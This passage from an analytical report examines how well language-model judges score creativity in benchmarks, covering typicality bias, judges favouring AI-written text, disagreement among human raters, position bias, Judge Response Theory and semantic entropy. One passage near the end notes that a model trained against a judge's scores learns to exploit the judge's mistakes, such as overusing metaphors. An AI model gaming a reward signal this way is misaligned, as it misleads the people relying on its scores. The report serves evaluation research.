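
An original slogan can be confusing or wrong for the brand, so it could easily lose the professionals' votes to a familiar one. Flexibility and elaboration had even less chance to influence the votes, because a single idea can't cover five perspectives and a one-sentence answer has little room for detail. Correlations near zero on those two dimensions would be unsurprising even if GPT-4o had scored them perfectly.

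People consider more than novelty even when asked specifically about creativity. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creative ideas. Lyu and colleagues had six models rate the importance of each, and counted a standard as part of a model's approach if its rating was reliably above the midpoint of the scale. Averaged over the models, 17 of the 26 met this threshold, including all eight related to novelty but only one of the five related to social and market context, which was credibility. Brand name, mass-market appeal and fashionability were among the lowest rated.

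Models may not use the factors they rate as important, so Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some of the 1,195 participants saw only a description of the product, while others also saw information about its context, such as its market or reputation. The extra information significantly changed people's creativity ratings but hardly changed the models'. This may matter for marketing, where voters already know what Nike and IKEA stand for and can use that knowledge when they choose. However, the six models were mostly small, cheap versions, and stronger judges may use context more.

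Comments from professional designers also suggest that originality is often not their first consideration. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 professionals compared AI-generated images, videos, web pages and apps, and explained their choices. Their comments suggest that they generally looked for usability first, then faithfulness to the prompt, and that visual appeal decided close contests. What they looked for also changed as the work progressed. For advertising images, typography came up in 3% of comments on early concepts and about 34% of comments on nearly finished work.

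People may prefer an idea partly because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and presents evidence of it in the preference data that companies use to train models. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model (a model before preference training) assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias, because people really do have these preferences.

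A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how typicality could affect a ranking:

log-odds that a voter picks A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + a × ln(probability of A / probability of B)

The probabilities are those the base model gives each text, and a is the strength of the bias. Suppose, for illustration, that a is only 0.1, the two texts are equally good, and A is 100 times as probable as B. The log-odds of voters picking A are then 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, so they pick A 61% of the time. That preference is as large as the gap between the professionals' first- and last-ranked models. Nobody has measured a for advertising professionals, who may be more tired of familiar ideas than the annotators were.

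Typicality bias can also make models more alike, because training on these preferences rewards conventional answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer open-ended prompts 50 times each. The 1,250 answers to a prompt for a metaphor about time fell into two main clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 prompts, the average embedding similarity between two models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, so answers from 25 people would be a fairer comparison.

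One prompt, similar to a marketing brief, asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When two models' answers are nearly the same, people can't choose between them by originality and have to judge wording or fit. But models aren't always too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that their output can be more varied than the human text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

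The marketing results don't suggest that professionals avoided originality. If they had, models with high originality scores would have tended to lose, but the correlations were slightly positive or, without GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly close to zero. The voting test weakly suggests that originality mattered more when the brief called for it. When judges voted for the more surprising answer, their mean correlation with the professionals was 0.19 on Insights, 0.31 on Ideas and 0.42 on Wild Ideas. But correlations were also highest on Wild Ideas under the other two sets of instructions, so this may only mean that those answers were easier to tell apart.

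A better test would show professionals each pair of ideas twice, asking once which is more original and once which they would use. If the two questions produced different rankings, preference and originality would be distinct in marketing. A judge whose originality scores matched the answers to the first question would be measuring originality well, even if it predicted the answers to the second badly.

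### Whether judges mistake detail and polish for originality

A judge may also be wrong about originality. A long, well-organised answer full of vivid detail can look more inventive than a plain one, even if its central idea is common. Surge gives an example that fits this explanation, in which the judge favoured a story for its metaphors but the expert writers did not.

*CreativityPrism* provides more systematic evidence, using questions from the same collection of Torrance-style tests that the Japanese benchmark adapted. In early trials, judges gave higher scores to wordy answers, especially from models that added greetings or polite closing remarks. They also failed to penalise answers that repeated one idea with superficial changes. The researchers addressed both problems by removing formatting and filler before judging. Benchmarks that skip this step may give models higher scores for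 adding polite remarks.

Language-model judges can also rate AI-written stories higher than people do. Beaty and colleagues studied 718 short stories by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Human raters found GPT-4's stories about as creative as the human ones, with averages of 2.94 and 2.93. A GPT-based judge gave GPT-4's stories an average of 3.92 and the human stories 3.09, a gap of 0.83 points, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. This is consistent with other studies in which judges favored AI-written stories, but it doesn't identify which features of the stories led to the higher scores.

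Polish alone may not explain why model judges favour AI-written answers. Beaty and colleagues trained a smaller judge to imitate the scores of three larger ones, and it too favoured AI-written answers, giving them an average of 33.5 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 22.1 for people's answers. They then had another model rewrite 25 answers by people to be more polished and 25 by models to be more casual, without changing the ideas. If the judge had been rewarding polish, the scores of people's answers should have risen sharply and those of the models' answers should have fallen. Instead, they rose by 0.40 and 0.52 points respectively, far less than the 11.4-point gap.

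This is the best evidence against the idea that judges simply reward style, but the sample was small and other benchmarks don't use the same judge. The rewriting also kept every idea, so more detailed answers stayed more detailed, and a judge that scores detail as originality would still pass the test.

It is also hard to tell whether a judge misreads originality when people don't agree on it. *CreativityPrism* had three annotators rate 42 answers to the Torrance-style questions. They agreed so little on originality that the study dropped it from that task and kept only fluency, flexibility and elaboration, where agreement was just above the study's minimum. The study also removed story writing and "just suppose" questions, which are very similar to Tasks III and II in the marketing study, because annotators found them too subjective to judge. The annotators were computer science researchers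 and the sample was small, so trained raters might agree more.

Researchers could test whether a judge's originality scores depend on ideas or on detail by varying the two separately. They could add several sentences of vivid detail to a common idea, cut an unusual idea to one plain sentence, and have people and the judge rate both for originality. If people rated the unusual idea higher but the judge rated the detailed one higher, the judge's scores would reflect detail rather than originality. If people also rated the detailed one higher, the judge would have the same tendency as people, and its scores might predict their preferences quite well.

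### Differences in taste

The last possibility is that people don't share a single preference for a judge to match. Suppose 55% of professionals choose model A's ideas over model B's 90% of the time, while the other 45% choose A only 25% of the time. Both groups have strong, opposite preferences, but A wins 61% of the votes overall, the same result as if everyone slightly preferred A. A judge whose choices match the smaller group's would rank B first and appear to be wrong, even though it agrees with nearly half of the professionals.

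Hopkins and colleagues argue that this kind of disagreement is informative and that benchmarks are wrong to treat it as error. Their roughly 15,000 judgments include pairwise choices, ratings from 1 to 5, and written explanations. The judgments cover five areas, including advertising images and landing pages, and three stages of work (early concepts, mock-ups and refinement). In each area, five professionals judged four models.

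Kendall's W measures agreement among raters and equals 1 when they all rank the models identically. For five unrelated rankings, its expected value is 0.2, not 0. If each W covers five people, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of them is (5W − 1)/4.

| Work | Stage | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | Early concepts | 0.345 | 0.18 |
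| Advertising images | Mock-ups | 0.436 | 0.30 |
| Advertising images | Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages | Early concepts | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Landing pages | Mock-ups | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Landing pages | Refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 |

These correlations are about as low as those between judges and professionals in the marketing study. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because these correlations compare individuals working on a few prompts, while the marketing ranking averages votes from hundreds of people. Still, the low correlations between individuals show that one professional's choices may be a poor predictor of another's.

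The professionals agreed more about advertising images as they began to focus on things they could check, such as legible text and contrast. They agreed less about landing pages after the first stage. By the last stage, every model produced an acceptable page, so people increasingly explained their choices by personal taste. The professionals also agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. For example, one reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Better models may therefore lead to less agreement about creative work, because fewer outputs have faults that everyone notices.

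The evidence that rankings change from stage to stage is weaker. Hopkins and colleagues write that no model led all three stages in any area, but by their own win rates, Gemini 3 Image led all three for brand images. In six of the 15 combinations of area and stage, the models' ratings didn't differ significantly, so some of the changes at the top may be due to chance. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their group of evaluators was small. They studied images, video and web design, and taste may play a different part in judging a sentence.

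Two people with identical tastes can disagree if they choose carelessly or find the options equally good, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that tastes differ. Having people judge the same pair twice would help to separate these explanations, but Hopkins and colleagues don't report doing this. If people agreed with each other only 60% of the time but repeated their own choices 90% of the time, they would have stable and different tastes. The disagreement would be mostly noise if they also repeated their own choices only 60% of the time.

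Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgments for each example and found that many pairs of answers split the annotators. Model judges matched people's ratings less well on answers that divided opinion than on others of similar overall quality. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an average rating is less informative when people disagree.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader separately. It rescales each reader's ratings to a 0–1 range so that harsh and generous readers are comparable, then treats a reader's preference as a weighted sum of measurable features of the text. Two readers can agree on the features of each text and still prefer different texts because they weight those features differently. If weights estimated from some of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices better than an average reader's weights did, the readers' disagreement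 would reflect a difference in taste.

The marketing voters cast about 16 votes each, which is too few for this kind of analysis. The differences between countries are the clearest sign that voters have distinct tastes, but voters within each country could disagree just as much. A smaller panel with several hundred votes per person, some of them repeated, would show whether the judges disagreed with every voter or only with the average.

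## How to use model judges in creativity benchmarks

Agreement between model judges and people varies so much with the task, the judge and the quality being scored that good agreement on one benchmark is weak evidence of good agreement on another. Benchmark builders therefore need to validate the judge on their own benchmark's outputs. How strict the validation should be depends on how people will use the scores.

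### Giving people and the judge the same task

To validate a judge, researchers should first have people and the judge rate the same outputs on the same question. The marketing study's scoring test didn't do this, so it couldn't show whether the judge was the problem. People should rate originality if the benchmark is meant to measure it, or choose between pairs of outputs if the benchmark is meant to predict which model people will want to use. Researchers with enough resources should collect both kinds of judgments.

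The outputs used to validate a judge should come from the kind of models the benchmark will rank. A judge validated on human-written stories may fail on AI-written ones, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in LitBench. Including very weak models can also make a judge look better than it is.

### Measuring human agreement first

Before testing a judge, researchers should measure how reproducible the human ranking is. They can randomly divide the raters into two groups, rank the models by each group's votes, and correlate the two rankings. They should divide the raters rather than the votes so that the same people's tastes don't shape both rankings.

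Each group supplies only half the votes, so the full ranking is more reliable than this correlation r suggests. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability:

reliability of the full ranking = 2r / (1 + r)

If rankings from the two halves of the human votes correlate at 0.6, the full ranking has a reliability of 0.75, and even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only 0.87 with it. If the halves correlate at 0.2, the perfect judge's expected correlation falls to 0.58, and collecting more votes will help more than trying more judges. A single split can produce a high correlation by chance, so researchers should average over many splits.

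For individual texts, researchers can compare the judge's agreement with people to that of one more person, as *LLM Discussion* did.

### Testing several judges and prompts

Changing a judge's prompt can greatly change how well it agrees with people, as it did for GPT-4o in the marketing study, so a result from one judge and one prompt may not be typical. But if researchers try many combinations and report the best one, its high agreement will be partly due to chance. They can avoid this by using some of the human ratings to choose the judge and prompt, then reporting agreement on the rest, which should ideally come from different tasks and models.

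A model's own creativity is some guide to how well it will judge. Beaty and colleagues had 74 models rate 1,862 responses that people had already rated. Models with higher scores on AGC-Bench tended to agree more with people (Spearman correlation 0.73).

A detailed rubric may not make a model judge more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges on pairs of long creative texts for which they had human preferences, running one model with reasoning both on and off. Without a rubric, the judges chose the text people preferred 51% to 64% of the time. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53% to 57%, but the other judges' accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

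If a judge scores several dimensions at once, its overall impression may affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored student essays, and scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved this effect. Repeating the same call and averaging the results made scores more stable, but no more accurate than a trained human rater's.

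Combined judges' scores also need to be validated separately, since a majority vote did worse than the best single judges in Han and Kim's test. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which judges would agree with human experts on each text, and gave those judges more weight. It matched the experts better than single judges or fixed panels did, but only on summaries and on answers drawn from retrieved documents, not on creative work.

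### Reporting the results

Researchers should report text-level and model-level agreement separately, each with a confidence interval. They should also give the number of models with every model-level correlation, because a correlation of 0.33 from 16 models is much weaker evidence than the same correlation from 70.

Each dimension needs its own scores and its own correlation with human ratings. Averaging GPT-4o's originality and elaboration scores for the marketing study's short stories would have combined a dimension that was weakly related to the professionals' preferences with one that was unrelated. Publishing the individual ratings also lets readers find ties and scores bunched at the top of the scale, which averages and correlations can hide.

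In some benchmarks, the judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an idea is original, and the score is the share of yes answers. Researchers can correct that share using human labels for a sample of outputs. Suppose the judge answers yes for 90% of the ideas that people call original and 30% of the rest. If it answers yes for 60% of a model's ideas, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a corrected estimate of this kind with confidence intervals, and shows that it can be more precise than an estimate from human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

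The correction can go wrong when researchers apply the judge's error rates for one model to another. Suppose half of a second model's ideas are also original, but its polished style leads the judge to rate 40% of the unoriginal ones as original. The judge will rate 65% of all its ideas as original. Correcting that figure with the error rates for the first model gives 58%, so the second model appears to lead by eight points when the two are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that a small leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

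### Repeating the validation when models change

A new version of a judge can score the same texts differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs, the average score shifted by more than chance would explain, with a largest shift of 133 points. A proportional shift on a 1-to-5 scale would be about 0.53 points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the nine models in the middle of GPT-4o's originality ranking on the inner-tube task and its companions. A leaderboard that uses a newer judge only for newly added models could therefore rank them too high or too low.

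Regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts can catch such changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Correcting the judge with human scores for 30 to 100 texts can then remove most of its overall harshness or leniency, but not its disagreements with people about particular texts. Staying on one version of the judge helps only while the provider offers it, and Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

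Benchmark makers should also revalidate the judge when the models under test change, even if the judge stays the same, because better models make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a judge can catch.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts needs no human ratings, but it isn't enough, because a consistent judge can still be biased toward one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including several released in early 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Qwen3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning that it almost always repeated its verdict. But when it saw every pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and one position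 won about 63% of the time.

Both judges ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, which makes high repeatability easy to achieve. Newer judges generally had less position bias. The share of wins by position was within half a percentage point of 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 but about eight points away for GPT-5.4.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still disagree with people. The next table uses Chen and colleagues' results for creative writing without a rubric. When a judge picks the same position in both orders, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. The last column excludes those pairs. It isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two columns if every comparison produced a clear choice.

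| Judge | Verdict changed with order | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 21% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 51% | 55% |

Kimi was the most consistent of these judges, but its consistent verdicts matched people's preferences only 57% of the time. DeepSeek changed its verdict on most pairs. On the rest, it matched people's preferences much more often, probably because those pairs were easier. Neither judge is good at the task as a whole, and a test of consistency alone would have strongly favoured Kimi.

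Norman and colleagues' results also show where newer judges have improved. JudgeBench tests whether a judge picks the objectively correct answer from a pair, while MT-Bench tests whether it picks the answer human experts preferred. The table gives each judge's agreement with the labels, measured by kappa.

| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 |
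| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The newer judges were far better at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench but barely better at predicting preferences on MT-Bench. Noise in the preferences probably limits how high kappa can go on MT-Bench, and the researchers turned off reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, creative work has no correct answer, so there is little reason to expect a judge that improves on JudgeBench to get better at scoring creativity. Han and Kim's larger Claude judges also agreed less with voters than a smaller one did.

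Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa because raw agreement exaggerates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. If judges would agree with people a third of the time by luck, 85% agreement implies a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, which would account for much of the difference. Reporting kappa is still sound advice, as long as it covers the same comparisons as the raw figure.

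To validate a judge, they recommend at least reporting kappa, showing each pair in both orders, running the judge three or more times, and using two or more benchmarks, including one based on preferences and one on correctness. They also advise checking a highly repeatable judge for position bias before calling it reliable. They recommend two benchmarks because the ranking of judges changed so much between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. For a creativity benchmark, human ratings of that benchmark's outputs would be more informative than either.

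### Judge Response Theory

When several judges score creative work, some are harsher than others and some distinguish good work from bad more sharply. Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed Judge Response Theory in 2019 to estimate these differences together with the quality of the work. It adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Beaty and colleagues applied it to the model judges in AGC-Bench, using a version called the graded response model:

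P(judge r gives text p a rating of at least k + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_r × (θ_p − β_r,k)))

Here θ_p is the quality of the text, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each judge has a threshold β_r,k for every step up the rating scale, and a severe judge has high thresholds. The discrimination α_r is how sharply the judge's ratings change with quality. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that the text is compared with the judge's threshold instead of another text.

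Suppose two judges rate stories from 1 to 5, both with a discrimination of 2.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Threshold for a 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold for a 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that a story of quality 0.5 gets at least a 4 | 73% | 27% |
| Quality that best explains a 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A 4 from the strict judge indicates a better story than a 4 from the lenient one. A 4 from the lenient judge and a 3 from the strict judge both indicate a quality of about 0.5, so they agree under the model. A judge's discrimination determines how much its ratings count. If a story's quality rises from 0 to 1, the lenient judge's chance of giving it at least a 4 rises from 50% to 88%. If that judge's discrimination were 0.5, the chance would rise only to 62%, so the same rating would be much weaker evidence of the story's quality.

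Software estimates the qualities, thresholds and discriminations together by finding the values that best fit all the ratings. Free tools for this include the jrt package for R, which is documented on R-universe.

In AGC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini rated 92,080 responses, with two of the three judges rating each one. Beaty and colleagues estimated a severity of 0.04 for Gemini, −0.46 for Grok and −0.90 for GPT-4.1 mini, the most lenient. With a discrimination of 1, a response of average quality would clear a typical threshold 71% of the time with GPT-4.1 mini and 49% with Gemini. Without a correction, a response could score higher just because its two judges were more lenient. The marketing study avoided this problem because each judge scored all 16 models, so a strict judge lowered every model's mean without changing the order much.

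The correction made little difference to the final ranking of 83 models, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from a single judge's uncorrected scores. Agreement between judges varied widely by task, from 0.88 on EQ-Bench's creative writing prompts to 0.30 on witty everyday observations, and statistical correction can't supply a shared standard when the judges lack one.

Judge Response Theory compares the judges with people only if people are among the raters. If all three judges overrate polished prose, the statistical model will treat polish as quality. It also assumes that a judge is equally severe with every model it scores, so it can't correct for a judge that is harsh to only one, as Claude was to Qwen3 on flexibility. Because discrimination depends on agreement with the other judges, a judge that noticed a fault the others missed could appear less discriminating.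 Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the same kind of statistical model on seven judges but assessed their agreement with people separately from their consistency when the prompt changed.

### AGC-Judge and the human evidence for it

Running several commercial judges on every new model is expensive, so Beaty and colleagues trained a smaller, open judge, AGC-Judge, to reproduce the corrected scores. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 48,299 corrected ratings, which took 20 minutes and cost $211. On new responses and new models, AGC-Judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the corrected ratings. On 8,803 responses from three benchmarks that weren't in its training data, the correlation was 0.83.

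Both figures measure agreement with other judges. They show that AGC-Judge is a good, cheap substitute for the three judges it imitates, even on unfamiliar tasks, but it would score just as well if those judges all made the same mistakes.

The human ratings cover 718 short stories, on which Beaty and colleagues also examined an earlier GPT-based judge. AGC-Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with these ratings, and the earlier judge's correlation with them was almost the same. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.80 with each other, so AGC-Judge agreed more closely with the earlier judge than with people.

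The difference came from the AI-written stories. On human-written stories, AGC-Judge's correlation was about 0.74 with both people and the earlier judge. On GPT-4's stories, it was 0.65 with people and 0.86 with the earlier judge. AGC-Judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher than the human ones on a scale from 1 to 5. This bias is smaller than the earlier judge's but still large.

Instructions can reduce the bias further. On the tasks where AGC-Judge had scored models' answers 11.4 points above people's, the gap fell to 7.4 points after Beaty and colleagues added a warning that judges tend to favour AI-written text and identified who had written each response. Some of the remaining gap could be a real difference in quality. These tests don't show whether AGC-Judge ranks current models as people would, because the stories came from only two models, both several generations old.

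### Measuring the range of ideas without a judge's opinion

A benchmark can also measure novelty and variety without asking any model for an opinion. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over different ideas. The model under test solves a problem one step at a time, for example how to free a stuck drawer with a few household objects. At each step:

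1. The model writes ten possible next steps.
2. A smaller language model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so that rewordings of one idea count once.
3. Software adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the steps in each group, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It calculates the entropy, H = −Σ P(C_i) × ln P(C_i), where P(C_i) is the total for group i.

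The model's most probable next step then becomes part of the solution, and the process repeats. The final score is the average entropy over all the steps.

If ten samples contain three ideas with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. Ten equally probable ideas would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally probable ideas, which is about 2.5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

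Three annotators compared three models' solutions to 50 problems and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choice at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.35 for one based on shared word sequences. With at most 150 comparisons, semantic entropy's lead over the embedding measure could easily be chance.

The annotators were asked about breadth, which is closer to flexibility than to originality. The evidence about novelty is weaker. Semantic entropy correlated at 0.23 to 0.48 with the novelty of finished solutions, as ranked by a model judge that had a correlation of 0.80 with people on 30 solutions. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of quality, but it relies on a language model to decide which ideas are the same, and that model matched people on only 78% of 55 test pairs.

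Semantic entropy also rewards variety whether or not the ideas work. On the household-object problems, the small, old model Vicuna 7B scored 2.19 and GPT-4o scored 2.08, but a panel of model judges gave them 0.22 and 0.63 for solving the task. The researchers found only weak correlations between the two measures when they compared problems within each model. Across their 14 models, the published scores have a Spearman correlation of about −0.49, so models with more varied ideas tended to have worse solutions. This isn't significant with 14 models, but it is a reason to publish usefulness scores alongside entropy. The 14 entropy scores are close together, between 1.96 and 2.19, which is equivalent to about seven to nine ideas out of ten. More samples per step might separate the models better.

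Semantic entropy is hard to calculate in practice, because it requires the probability of each word the model writes, and Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their study don't release these probabilities. There is also little reason to expect semantic entropy to predict preferences, since the advertising professionals didn't reliably favour the models with more varied answers.

### What evidence each use needs

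A judge too inaccurate to rank models may still be good enough to discard bad outputs. Suppose an agency generates 100 slogans, 20 of them unusable, and a judge discards the 30 with the lowest scores. If 15 of those are unusable, the share of unusable slogans falls from 20% to about 7%. The agency also loses 15 usable slogans, but this hardly matters if it needs only one. In a benchmark that ranks 16 similar models, however, even small scoring errors can change the order.

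A judge has to meet a higher standard when it is used as a training reward, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates metaphors, the model will learn to write too many of them. Good agreement with human readers on ordinary outputs doesn't rule this out, since training may lead to texts unlike any in the validation set. People need to compare the model's writing before and after training.

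| Use | Evidence needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out weak outputs | How many of the outputs the judge discards people would have kept, and how many bad ones it misses | Partly. Judges usually ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo near the bottom in marketing, but that is evidence about a weak model, not about individual weak outputs. |
| Tracking one model over time | A fixed judge and a regularly rescored set of texts, plus blind comparisons showing that people notice the same improvements | Partly. Sunkavalli tested the rescoring method on student essays, not on creative work. |
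| Ranking close competitors | High model-level agreement among models of similar quality, with a narrow interval and a reliable human ranking | Not for creative work. Two of Han and Kim's judges came close for general chat, with systems further apart than the marketing models. |
| Serving as a training reward | Blind comparisons in which people prefer the model's writing after training | Only indirectly. When the trained story judge in LitBench picked the best and worst of 64 stories, people preferred its best 57% of the time. |
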